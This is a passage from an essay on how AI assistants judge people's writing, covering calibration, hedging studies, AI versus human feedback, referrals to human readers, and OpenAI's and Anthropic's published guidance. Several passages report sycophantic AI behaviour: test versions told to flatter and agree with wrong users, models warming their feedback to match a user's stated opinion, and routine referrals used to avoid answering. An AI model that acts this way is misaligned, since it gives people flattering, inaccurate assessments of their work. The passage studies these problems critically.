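| Always "promising" (70%) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Always "possibly promising" (40%) | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 60% or 20%, depending on the evidence | 0 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Hedging every reply by the same amount can correct overconfidence, but a novelist can't learn from it whether her chapter is one of the stronger ones.

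The Brier score also gives a reviewer no reason to exaggerate. If a reviewer thinks a chapter has a 20 percent chance, saying so gives an expected score of 0.16, while saying 70 percent worsens it to 0.41. A thumbs-up button encourages exaggeration, because the novelist will probably prefer the higher number.

### How people read uncertain wording

The example had to assume how the novelists would interpret "promising." *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested more explicit phrases by measuring how often people relied on an AI's answer to a trivia question, depending on how the answer began.

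| How the answer began | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of 4 percent, which suggests that each phrase got few ratings, so small differences mean little. Still, people relied on "I would answer it's", which doesn't state a confidence level, at least as much as on "I'm pretty sure it's". An assistant that never mentions its confidence may therefore seem fairly confident.

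*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in longer answers by asking 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions and giving some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but…", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some wrong answers, though apparently fewer than without the hedges. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

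The researchers attached the hedges at random to right and wrong answers, so people couldn't have used them to tell which answers to doubt. The hedges probably helped by making people more cautious in general, since people had trusted the system too much. Participants could also open the sources the system linked to. The impersonal hedge had a weaker effect, which matters for creative work, where assistants often use phrases like "writing is subjective". That phrase is about writing in general and expresses no doubt about the assistant's own judgement.

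The probability a model assigns to its own answer may be a better guide to whether the answer is right than the wording of its explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this internal confidence with the confidence of people who read the model's explanations. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For the three models tested, internal confidence was higher for the right answer in 75 to 78 percent of pairs. For people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was only 59 or 60 percent, when guessing would give 50. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

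The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose and fell with the wording. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The length of an eight-paragraph assessment may therefore raise a reader's confidence even if a hedge at the end lowers it.

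Steyvers and colleagues examined the effect of honest wording by keeping only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people judged the model's accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers didn't improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions.

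This helps explain why hedges improved people's answers in the medical experiment but not in this one. People who doubted the search engine could follow links, but those who doubted the model mostly had only their own guesses. If the assistant tells the novelist that it isn't sure the last scene works, she is better placed than they were, because she can reread the scene or show it to a friend.

Experiments in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggest that an AI's certainty still affects people's confidence in their own decisions. Participants' confidence was 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. It made no difference to their confidence whether they also got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither.

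People also don't seem to learn when to doubt an assistant just by using it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had assistants argue for wrong answers to questions on which people had been 95 percent confident on average. The assistants persuaded them 29 percent of the time. If people had found out earlier whether the assistant's answers were right, a helpful assistant persuaded them more than an unhelpful one. Without that feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. The novelist gets almost no such feedback, so she depends more than most on the assistant stating its doubts accurately.

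### An assistant that avoids doubt

Developers may worry that users will dislike an assistant that admits doubt. The November 2026 study by Naveed and Fain tested the frank and ordinary versions of GPT-5.4-mini against two flattering ones, although the versions differed in more than how they expressed doubt. The frank version had to separate what it knew from what it was unsure of and "never project false confidence". The mildly flattering version had to use a "reassuring, confident register" and minimise doubt, on the grounds that doubt could undermine the user's confidence. The strongly flattering version had to agree with users even when they were wrong, and to avoid "I don't know" if it would make them less confident.

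All four versions answered 53 or 54 percent of a general-knowledge test correctly. They differed greatly when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer to questions designed to expose false beliefs. The table also covers the study's discussions of public policy.

| Version | Correct after pressure from the user | Discussions that strengthened the person's opinion | Discussions that lowered the person's confidence |
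|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 82% | 19% | 14% |
| Ordinary | 60% | 28% | 4% |
| Mildly flattering | 45% | 28% | 7% |
| Strongly flattering | 9% | 26% | 10% |

The frank version deserved the most trust, but participants rated their trust in it at 3.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary version. Neither flattering version got significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one for trust, respect or satisfaction, and judging by the last column, neither protected people's confidence any better. A developer who made today's assistants more reassuring would apparently gain little goodwill and make them much less accurate.

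Naveed and Fain say they cannot tell how much of this was due to expressed doubt, because the versions also differed in how warm they were and how readily they agreed. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that warmth had no significant effect on trust in a conversational AI, so people may have objected more to the frank version's disagreement than to its tone. In that case, an assistant could admit doubt without losing much trust.

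### Disclaimers, politeness and bad news

Most chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" near the conversation. Critics object that people ignore it. People have some reason to, because the same line appears under excellent and terrible judgements, so it doesn't help them tell the two apart.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this line with fuller warnings. In the study, 500 American adults saw five conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. One group saw only the standard line. The others first went through a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad reply. They had to wait five seconds at each card and rate its importance. Trust in AI for health information averaged 2.7 on a five-point scale among people who saw the cards and 3.1 among those who saw only the line. Cards about health risks lowered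 trust more than cards about general risks, while adding an explanation of how language models work made no clear difference.

People evidently respond to a warning that they have to read and that concerns their own situation. The experiment doesn't show that the standard line is useless, because every group saw some warning. The cards didn't make people more confident overall about deciding when to use AI. People who knew more about AI gained confidence from them, but people who disliked effortful thinking lost some. People still preferred a chatbot to a web search for company when they were lonely, whichever warning they had read. Warnings may have just as little effect on a novelist who mainly wants encouragement.

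Another objection is that a hedge can be a polite way to express a negative opinion. "The pacing might benefit from another look" could mean that the assistant isn't sure about the pacing, or that it has found the chapter's worst fault. Naveed and Fain tested how often models avoid disagreeing directly, using more than 8,000 prompts that included requests for advice and posts by people who had behaved badly. The ordinary model avoided direct disagreement 81 percent of the time and the frank version 54 percent.

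Their instructions for the mildly flattering version show how this can mislead. The assistant was to sound confident in general but raise any concerns "gently, tentatively". Following these instructions, it would call her dialogue superb and suggest that the pacing might need work. If she took the wording literally, she would conclude that it was surer of the praise than of the criticism, and she might spend her time on the wrong problem.

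An assistant should hedge each claim according to the evidence for it, whether the news is good or bad. It can tell a writer without hedging that the first conflict comes on page nine, since she can turn to the page, but it should say only that agents "may" stop reading before then.

Some people may also hear doubt as criticism. If the novelist asks whether she has talent and the assistant says that it can't tell from one chapter, she may suspect a tactful no. That suspicion is reasonable if the assistant tells other writers that they are gifted. Suppose 30 of every 100 writers are gifted. The assistant tells 27 of those 30 that they are gifted, wrongly tells 28 of the other 70 the same thing, and tells everyone else that it can't tell. Only 3 of the 45 writers who hear "I can't tell" are gifted, so that answer is evidence that a writer isn't.

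The answer would not be bad news if the assistant gave it to everyone who showed it a single chapter, and the assistant could tell her, "I'd say the same about any writer's first chapter." She may still be disappointed, but she would have no reason to treat the reply as a judgement of her. Direct evidence on how writers take such replies is scarce.

An assistant that declines to answer some questions may also lose credibility on others. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that when an AI withheld advice on some questions, users with low perceived expertise became less likely to accept the advice it did give. A beginning writer who hears that the assistant can't judge her talent might dismiss its correct remark about a point-of-view slip. The assistant could reduce that risk by explaining that she can check the slip on page three, but that one chapter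 contains too little evidence to judge her talent.

### Asking for the writer's own view first

An assistant can ask the novelist to assess her chapter before giving its own opinion. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they accept advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, in a summary of earlier research, that cognitive forcing may reduce over-reliance but takes effort.

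Her own assessment also lets her see how much the assistant has influenced her. If she gave the chapter 6 out of 10, the assistant gave it 9 and she now thinks it deserves 8, she has moved two-thirds of the way to its opinion. She can then ask whether its reasons justified moving that far.

The assistant may repeat the novelist's own view, as the ordinary model nearly always did in Naveed and Fain's test when users said they liked a text. Telling the model to put accuracy first reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Its feedback was still warmer in 65 percent of the cases where the warmth changed. When users said they disliked the text, the ordinary model's feedback was warmer in only 2 percent of the cases where the warmth changed, so a modest novelist would probably hear that her doubts were justified. She can avoid this by writing down her assessment before she opens the chat and not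 sharing it until the assistant has replied.

### Feedback modelled on a writing centre

Human tutors have long had to help writers without taking over their work. Many American universities run writing centres, where students discuss drafts with a tutor. The early centres, in the 1940s, mostly corrected papers, but by the 1980s many had begun to focus on helping students become better writers. Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, interviewed ten tutors and based an AI system called Writor on their methods. Eight of the tutors said they respond as readers, describing what they understood or where they got lost. One never gives students more than four words in a row, because students tend to adopt any sentence the tutor offers.

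Writor first asks what the text is for, who will read it and what the writer wants to improve. The writer can choose from five suggested goals or add others. Writor then highlights passages and comments on them, starting with no more than five criticisms and three pieces of praise. A criticism might be phrased as a question, use an analogy or begin "As a reader, I feel". The system is supposed to leave all the rewriting to the writer.

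Writor's praise has to name what works. Instead of "great job", it might write that "your last sentence clearly summarizes the paragraph and strengthens your argument". Liu and colleagues chose this approach partly to avoid sycophancy, and paired the praise with slightly more criticism. Of the 36 pieces of praise they checked, about 92 percent referred to specific details of the sentence.

Thirty writing teachers, tutors and AI researchers tried the system. They rated its balance of praise and criticism 3.8 out of 5, the highest of any aspect of the feedback, and its overall helpfulness 3.0. They generally thought its feedback was better than an ordinary chatbot's but worse than an instructor's or a writing centre's. One complained that ChatGPT always found something to change, even in text that needed no more work.

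These ratings show that experienced teachers recognise the approach, but not that it gives writers a more accurate view of their work. The study included no student writers and no control group, and only eight of the thirty participants used their own writing. The comparison with chatbots was based on participants' general impressions.

A system that avoids verdicts still has authority. One tutor said such specific, highlighted comments would make them feel "pressured" to make changes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even a system that rewrites nothing steers a writer through what it praises, criticises or ignores. If Writor highlights three sentences on page two, the novelist may assume page four is fine.

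### One reply, rewritten four ways

Suppose the novelist has submitted her chapter and received this reply:

> "This is a promising opening with lovely dialogue, though writing is subjective and I could be wrong. You might consider tightening the pacing."

It hedges twice, but she can't tell what the assistant is unsure of or how serious the pacing problem is. The same reply could instead report a reader's reactions:

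> "On page three I was following Anna's thoughts and suddenly got her brother's, so I had to go back. I didn't worry about anyone until the landlord knocked on page nine. After that I wanted to know what happened."

Now she knows where the trouble is, and she can decide whether the confusion on page three is deliberate. The assistant also claims little authority, since it describes only one reading. But it doesn't answer her question about sending the chapter to agents, and it probably didn't worry about anyone. It is really predicting how human readers will react, so "Many readers will have to go back on page three" would be more honest, although it is a stronger claim. She could check this by giving the chapter to a friend without mentioning page three.

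The assistant could also tie its praise to a passage:

> "The argument on page six works because Anna and her brother talk about the car when they are really angry about the will. But on page four, she explains her whole childhood in one speech, which leaves nothing to guess."

This tells her what she did well, so she can try to do it again. It is also harder to fake than "lovely dialogue", because the assistant has to find a passage that fits the praise. But one good argument is weak evidence about the whole chapter, and an assistant that tends to flatter can nearly always find one. The comparison with page four partly guards against that. She would learn more if the assistant also told her which of the two was more typical.

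If she wants an overall judgement, it could give a range:

> "I expect most experienced editors to rate this chapter between 4 and 7 out of 10 for readiness to send. The point-of-view slip lowers my estimate and the dialogue raises it."

The range shows that there is no single correct score, and it specifies whose opinion the assistant is predicting. If the assistant means that it expects 80 percent of editors' ratings to fall inside its ranges, a reference panel could test that. But numbers can make a reply look more exact than it is, and a hopeful writer may remember only the 7. The reply also doesn't explain why the range is wide. Editors might disagree that much, or they might all say 5 while the assistant is unsure what they would say. A range of 2 to 9 would include nearly every editor's rating, but it wouldn't help her decide anything.

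Finally, the assistant could give a plain opinion and specify what would change it:

> "I wouldn't send it yet, because the first conflict comes too late. I'd change my mind if you're writing for readers who expect a slow start, or if two people who don't know you kept reading past page nine without encouragement."

She gets a direct answer, with no criticism disguised as uncertainty, and learns what to find out next. But this reply sounds the most like a verdict of the four. A discouraged writer might stop reading after the first sentence, and a hopeful one might decide without checking that her readers love slow starts. The assistant may also have named conditions that make no difference to its judgement. She can test this by submitting the same chapter in a new chat and mentioning that its readers expect a slow start. If the assistant still objects to the late conflict in the same words,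 the condition was a hedge that had no effect on its judgement.

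## When should an assistant send people to human judges?

An assistant should refer someone to another person when that person can supply something the assistant can't, and it should answer as much of the question as possible in the same reply. The person might have better judgement, though in studies with students, AI feedback does about as well on average as human feedback. Even an assistant with good judgement can't accept a manuscript or be one of its intended readers, and it seldom knows how the author wrote two years ago.

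### What a human judge adds

Some people's opinions matter because they decide the outcome. A literary agent who finds the novelist's opening too slow can turn the book down, whether or not the agent has good taste. An assistant can only predict that decision. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large conference on AI research, left acceptance decisions to people when they gave each of 22,977 papers an AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*).

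Human judges matter because they belong to the audience. Mills's guide for students, *Getting the most out of AI feedback*, argues that AI feedback will never be enough because chatbots "never experience our writing". Mills once drafted a description of a workshop for teachers and asked Claude to comment on the drafts. Claude called each new draft a big improvement, and the final version listed every point and activity Mills had planned. The workshop's organiser suggested cutting the overwhelming detail. Mills was indignant for a few hours and then decided that the organiser was right.

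One reader is a small sample, though. Suppose 30 percent of the novel's likely readers would give up before page nine. If the novelist shows the chapter to one of them, she has a 30 percent chance of finding out. If she shows it to three who don't influence one another, the chance that at least one gives up is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

A teacher or a member of her writing group may also know how her work has changed. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, researchers worry that teachers who hand too much feedback to ChatGPT will stop seeing their students' progress and common mistakes, which help them decide what to teach next. *Writer-Defined AI Personas for On-Demand Feedback Generation* (2023) cites interviews showing that creative writers also learn what particular people are like and choose whom to ask for feedback accordingly.

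Human judges may also have to answer for their advice. A supervisor who tells a student that a thesis is ready will have to face the student if the examiners fail it, so the supervisor has a reason to read it carefully. But a friend loses nothing by being too kind, and a freelance editor may earn more by recommending more editing.

### What human judges lack

Human judges are mainly short of time. A teacher who commented on the Hechinger Report's article calculated that spending 20 minutes on an essay from each of 120 students would take 40 hours. AAAI-26 needed more than 28,000 people for its human review process, while its AI system produced all its reviews in less than a day for under a dollar a paper.

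Giving feedback also tires people, and writers know it. One teaching assistant interviewed for *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) said that giving explicit comments on so many papers "can get fatiguing". In *Making the Write Connections* (2025), writers said they mostly relied on other people when revising, but one valued AI for the first round of polishing because it spared friends from reading an early draft.

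Human feedback also varies in quality. At AAAI-26, authors' opinions of how thorough their reviews were varied more for human reviews than for AI ones. Huang, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Inspo*, gave eight creative writers a text editor that let them ask either AI models or paid online workers for suggestions. Over a week, the writers turned to the workers less and less, because the AI was faster and its quality more consistent. But those workers were strangers hired for small tasks, so the result is weak evidence about feedback from a good editor or a trusted friend.

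Human judges can be unfair too. Some respondents at AAAI-26 valued the AI review as an impartial safeguard against differences between reviewers and some kinds of malicious behaviour. An assistant has no competing paper of its own, but it can still judge unfairly, as the experiments on names and dialect found.

### How AI and human feedback compare

The broadest comparison is *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025), which combined 41 studies of 4,813 students. The average difference in students' performance between AI and human feedback was 0.25 standard deviations, with a 95 percent range from −0.11 to 0.60, so it could easily be zero. Students' opinions of the feedback didn't differ significantly. Results varied across the studies far more than chance would explain, so AI feedback is probably better in some settings and worse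 in others.

Individual studies suggest where people do better than AI. *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students' Writing* (Steiss, Tate and colleagues, 2024) used 200 history essays by American students aged roughly 11 to 18. Sixteen experienced evaluators had commented on the essays after three hours of training, spending 20 to 25 minutes on each. The researchers had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, comment on the same essays, and rated both sets of comments from 1 to 5.

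| What the researchers rated | Trained evaluators | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the criteria for a good history essay | 3.40 | 3.64 |
| Gives clear directions for improvement | 3.65 | 3.27 |
| Is accurate | 4.55 | 4.00 |
| Picks the right things to work on next | 3.92 | 3.09 |
| Has a supportive tone | 4.28 | 4.02 |

Human evaluators' biggest advantage over ChatGPT was in choosing what a student should work on next. ChatGPT's comments were also less accurate on the best essays (3.31) than on the weakest (4.42). One student wrote that Rosa Parks had handed out flyers for the Montgomery bus boycott. The human evaluator suggested checking the source, since Jo Ann Robinson and her students had probably handed them out, but ChatGPT accepted the mistake and asked what was on the flyers.

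The model is now very old, and the researchers could often tell which comments were ChatGPT's, which may have influenced their ratings. The human evaluators were also better than most people could find. They were trained and paid, and most had taught writing for more than 15 years. On the other hand, they weren't the students' own teachers, so the study didn't capture any benefit of a teacher knowing the student.

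Far more capable systems than GPT-3.5 can also struggle to set priorities. AAAI-26 used one in late 2025, and authors and committee members gave 5,834 ratings of individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points they hadn't considered (0.61). But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (0.38). Rashkin and colleagues had also found that models giving feedback on fiction often missed a story's biggest problem.

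The AAAI-26 results probably make the AI look somewhat better than it was. Responding was voluntary, and authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Authors may have found these reviews easier to like because they came without scores. Among the reviewers and senior committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. These answers are a good reason to use both AI and human reviewers.

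Adding a person to AI feedback doesn't always make a detectable difference. In *ChatGPT as an automated writing evaluation tool*, Ding, Zou and Kohnke (2025) studied 77 graduate students in two writing classes in Hong Kong. One class revised a literature review using ChatGPT's feedback alone. In the other, an experienced writing teacher from the research team first refined ChatGPT's comments and added explanations. On a five-point scale, the second class improved by 0.62 points on organisation and 0.30 on content, compared with 0.27 and 0.17 in the first class, but neither difference was statistically significant.

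Only the difference in grammar was, and only just (p = 0.049). The researchers made seven comparisons. If the teacher had made no difference at all and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant is

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30

The study was also too small to rule out a useful benefit for organisation, where one might expect a teacher to help most.

There is better evidence for the reverse arrangement, in which AI helps a human judge. Lu and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 354 students on an economics course. Teaching assistants wrote feedback either alone or with AI suggestions that they could adopt, edit or dismiss. They had to confirm every comment before a student saw it. Revisions by students who got the AI-assisted feedback were 0.50 standard deviations better, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. These students did no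 better on a later test of what they had learned.

Some comparisons may undervalue human feedback because an AI does the judging. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared 3,021 comments by 61 American teachers with comments by six models on the same kind of school essay. They first used a panel of AI judges to remove invalid comments. The panel accepted almost everything from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but flagged 448 of the teachers' comments.

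The researchers read those 448 and found that some were useless, such as "same comment as earlier", but others were good. The good comments that the judges had rejected included personal remarks ("I love that you stay in contact with the library"), terse corrections such as "comma after to", and comments on contradictions that only someone who had read the whole essay could see. An automated comparison can therefore count a good comment as a mistake.

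The models' own comments were also narrower. Corrections made up 56 percent of them, compared with 25 percent of the teachers'. The teachers seldom asked questions or remarked on how a passage had affected the reader, and the models did so even less often. So a person who shows the novelist where they got lost gives her something an assistant is less likely to offer unless she asks.

### Do people follow a referral?

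Nobody appears to have measured how often people follow an assistant's advice to consult another person about their work. The nearest evidence concerns mental health crises, where the stakes and obstacles are very different.

*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* describes an automated tool that encouraged people at risk to contact crisis services. In the follow-up survey, no participant reported having done so, although daily surveys recorded three cases. The most common reason for not contacting them was that people didn't think it would help. People seem to follow referrals from human counsellors more often. In *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*, 120 of 247 young people (49 percent) contacted the service or person that a counsellor had recommended. In a study of crisis-line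 callers summarised in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, 42 percent followed a referral to health care.

These studies differ in too many ways to show that people ignore a referral because it comes from a machine. They suggest that many people won't follow a referral, whoever makes it, and that access affects whether they do. Among the crisis-line callers, 60 percent of those with health insurance followed the referral, compared with only 36 percent of those without.

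When assistants suggest that people seek help from others, they rarely ask what might prevent it. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts to one of 17 chatbots and then declined outside help. Every chatbot recommended help at first. After the user declined, only 2 percent of the replies that still recommended outside help asked about barriers to seeking it. A novelist who is told to find a reader may also face barriers. She may not know anyone who reads her kind of book, or may be too embarrassed to ask, and an assistant could find out with one question.

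The conversation itself may also make a person less inclined to consult anyone else. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 592 people described a personal problem, named someone they would normally discuss it with, and then talked it over with either an agreeable or a neutral version of GPT-4o. Those who had talked to the agreeable version expected to need more effort to make their friend, partner or relative understand than those who had talked to the neutral one (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

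Both effects are small. The average person in the agreeable group felt more talked out than about 60 percent of the neutral group, compared with the 50 percent expected if there were no effect. In a longer experiment, 1,364 people were assigned to an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. People with the agreeable AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with others.

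The participants discussed personal problems rather than their work, and the first experiment measured what they expected of a conversation, not whether they had it. Still, if an assistant praises a chapter warmly for half an hour and then suggests finding a second reader, the writer may no longer see a need for one.

Researchers could fairly easily measure whether people act on an assistant's suggestion to consult a human judge. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), participants talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes and reported two to three weeks later whether they had followed its advice. A similar study could ask writers whether they had shown their chapter to anyone.

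It could also test ways to make a referral easier to follow. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* discusses a "warm handoff", in which a chatbot connects the user directly to a human counsellor instead of giving a phone number. Similarly, an assistant might draft a novelist's message asking someone to read her chapter. Whether warm handoffs from chatbots work is still unknown.

### The case against routine referral

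A referral can be a way to avoid answering. If an assistant ends every reply by recommending "a trusted friend or a professional editor", a novelist learns no more about her manuscript from that advice than she would from hedges on every sentence. She may have asked the assistant because she has already tried her friends. If the assistant sees a point-of-view slip on page three, it should point it out, whoever else she consults.

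Referral also doesn't help people who have nobody to consult, and they may be the ones who need an assistant most. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, made a similar point about medical advice in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), saying that advice from AI is "substantially better than nothing" when care is hard to afford or reach. Steiss and colleagues likewise thought ChatGPT could be useful when no well-trained teacher was available, even though their evaluators gave better feedback.

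If people followed referrals about their writing as often as the crisis-line callers did, an assistant that only referred them would leave 58 percent with no assessment. If it also gave its own assessment, everyone would have at least one.

The opposite risk is that people stop at the assistant's answer. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports a poll in which 42 percent of Americans who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a professional. Some of them presumably had no need to. Someone asking about a comma doesn't need a second opinion, and if an assistant recommends one anyway, people learn to ignore its referrals.

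It often makes sense to use the assistant first, because a human reader can come to a chapter fresh only once. If the novelist gives her three best readers a draft with faults that an assistant could have found, they will focus on those faults, and they will already know the story when they see the next draft. Adam Rodman, a doctor who studies AI at Harvard Medical School, gave OPB similar advice about health, recommending language models for people who are about to see a doctor or have just seen one.

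A human judge can also be the wrong one, as Allan Brooks's friends were. Telling him to ask a person would not have helped, but telling him to ask someone who teaches number theory to find the first false step might have.

### What a useful referral contains

A referral is useful when the assistant says what kind of person to ask and what to ask them, and also gives whatever assessment it already can. The wording of the question matters because people tend to answer "Is it good?" politely. Asking an experienced reader what to fix first is particularly useful, since assistants are weakest at setting priorities.

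For the novelist who wants to know whether her chapter is ready for agents, the assistant might write:

> "I suggest fixing the point-of-view slip on page three and bringing the first conflict forward. You could then give the chapter to three people who read this kind of novel and don't know you well, and ask them to mark where their attention wandered. I can't tell you whether an agent will take it, so I suggest trying a few first and keeping the others for a later draft."

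Readers find it easier to mark a page than to give a verdict, and their marks show the writer where to look. She shouldn't mention the assistant's concerns beforehand, because her readers may then find the problems they expect. Once they have finished, she could show the assistant's notes to the most experienced reader and ask which to ignore, much as the teaching assistants did with AI suggestions on economics essays. If she knows nobody suitable, the assistant can suggest a writing group and help her draft a message to it.

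A student whose essay is due at nine the next morning needs a different reply:

> "Your second paragraph answers a different question from the one on the assignment sheet, so I'd rewrite that first, then add the two missing sources. I'd leave the style alone tonight. When you get the essay back, you could ask your tutor which single change would have raised the mark most."

Advice to see a tutor before submitting would be useless at eleven at night. The student can check the main criticism by comparing the paragraph with the assignment sheet, because the assistant may have picked a minor problem. Seeing the tutor is still useful after the deadline, when the tutor can explain a decision that the assistant could only have guessed at. But if the student needs something only the tutor can grant, such as an extension, the assistant should tell them to write to the tutor straight away.

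Someone who asks "Am I clever enough for medical school?" wants an ability judgement, for which one conversation provides very little evidence. The assistant could reply:

> "I can't tell how clever you are from a chat, and I'd say the same to anyone. To find out how close you are to getting in, you could look up the entry requirements at the schools you'd apply to and take a timed practice admissions test. Then you could show the results to a science teacher who has taught you for at least a year and ask what would most improve your chances."

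This replaces a question about a fixed trait with one that evidence can help answer. The teacher has seen over many months how the person copes with difficult material, and an admissions office can explain how it weighs grades against test results. A current medical student would know more about the workload. None of them can see the person's intelligence directly either, and a teacher may underestimate a pupil for bad reasons. If the teacher is discouraging, the person should ask what the opinion is based on and show the same results to someone else. A person with no teacher to ask can still look up the requirements and take the practice test.

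## How much authority should an assistant claim?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published instructions on how their models should judge people's work. Both companies want the models to criticize honestly and people to keep thinking for themselves. These aims can conflict when a novelist asks for a yes-or-no verdict on her manuscript, because a plain answer gives her less reason to judge it herself. Philosophers have long argued about how far people should defer to human experts, and much of that debate also applies to AI assistants.

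### OpenAI's instructions

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to act as a "firm sounding board" when someone asks for a critique, not as a sponge that hands out praise. The rule applies even to small pieces of work, such as a haiku in one of the examples. In another example, two users submit identical proofs, which deserve the same assessment whoever sent them.

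The same version ranks the possible outcomes when the assistant may be wrong. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst of all, a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't settle how sure the assistant must be before it drops the hedge, because that depends on how much worse a confident mistake is than a hedged one. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −6 points, and p is the chance that the answer is right. The expected values are then

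confident answer: 2p − 6(1 − p) = 8p − 6

hedged answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The assistant should stay silent when p is below 50 percent, hedge when it is between 50 and about 83 percent, and answer confidently when it is higher. If a confident mistake lost 2 points instead of 6, the assistant should answer confidently whenever p was above 50 percent, and hedging would never be the best choice. Both sets of values fit OpenAI's ranking.

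The assistant should normally express doubt in ordinary language and give percentages only on request, such as when a novelist asks for a numerical forecast of how literary agents will respond. It should also present its opinions as subjective, not as uncertain. "I prefer quieter openings" does this, while "I could be wrong about this opening" treats a preference as a guess at some fact. But if most agents would stop reading before page nine, calling that objection a matter of taste misuses the rule by making the objection sound weaker than it is.

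According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later version of the Spec, from August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how to handle false premises. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a larger revision in October 2026, which was organised around five values, including honesty and human agency, and dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains, users can still ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

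In the October 2026 version, OpenAI also warns against deciding for people. It tells the model to raise things a user might have overlooked, such as the chance of regretting an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). By that standard, an assistant could warn the novelist that an agent who rejects her book may not want to see it again, but it should still help with the covering letter if she decides to send the chapter.

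### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. Anthropic wants Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to avoid even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. It calls deliberately vague answers meant to placate people "epistemic cowardice", and wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic".

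Claude should also be wary of promoting its own views and should encourage people to reason for themselves. Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that people would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for working code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve, as a novelist taking a writing class more or less has.

The two companies differ most on what a user can change. OpenAI gives every rule a level of authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists the rule against sycophancy at the user level, where only an explicit instruction overrides it. The rule on expressing uncertainty was one level lower, where context alone could override it. An assistant could therefore omit hedges for a user who seemed to want short answers, even if the user hadn't asked it to.

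Anthropic treats honesty as nearly absolute. Users can ask Claude for harsh feedback, which changes the tone of its assessment but not the content. The honesty rules apply to everything Claude sincerely asserts. Suppose the novelist writes, "Tell me it's brilliant, whatever you think." OpenAI's rules give its model some room to comply because she asked explicitly. Claude could do so only if the praise were openly a performance and she would recognise it as one.

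Mowshowitz sees a broader contrast between OpenAI's use of principles and rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision widened it. Good character may handle unforeseen requests better, but rules are easier to test.

### Do the models follow the instructions?

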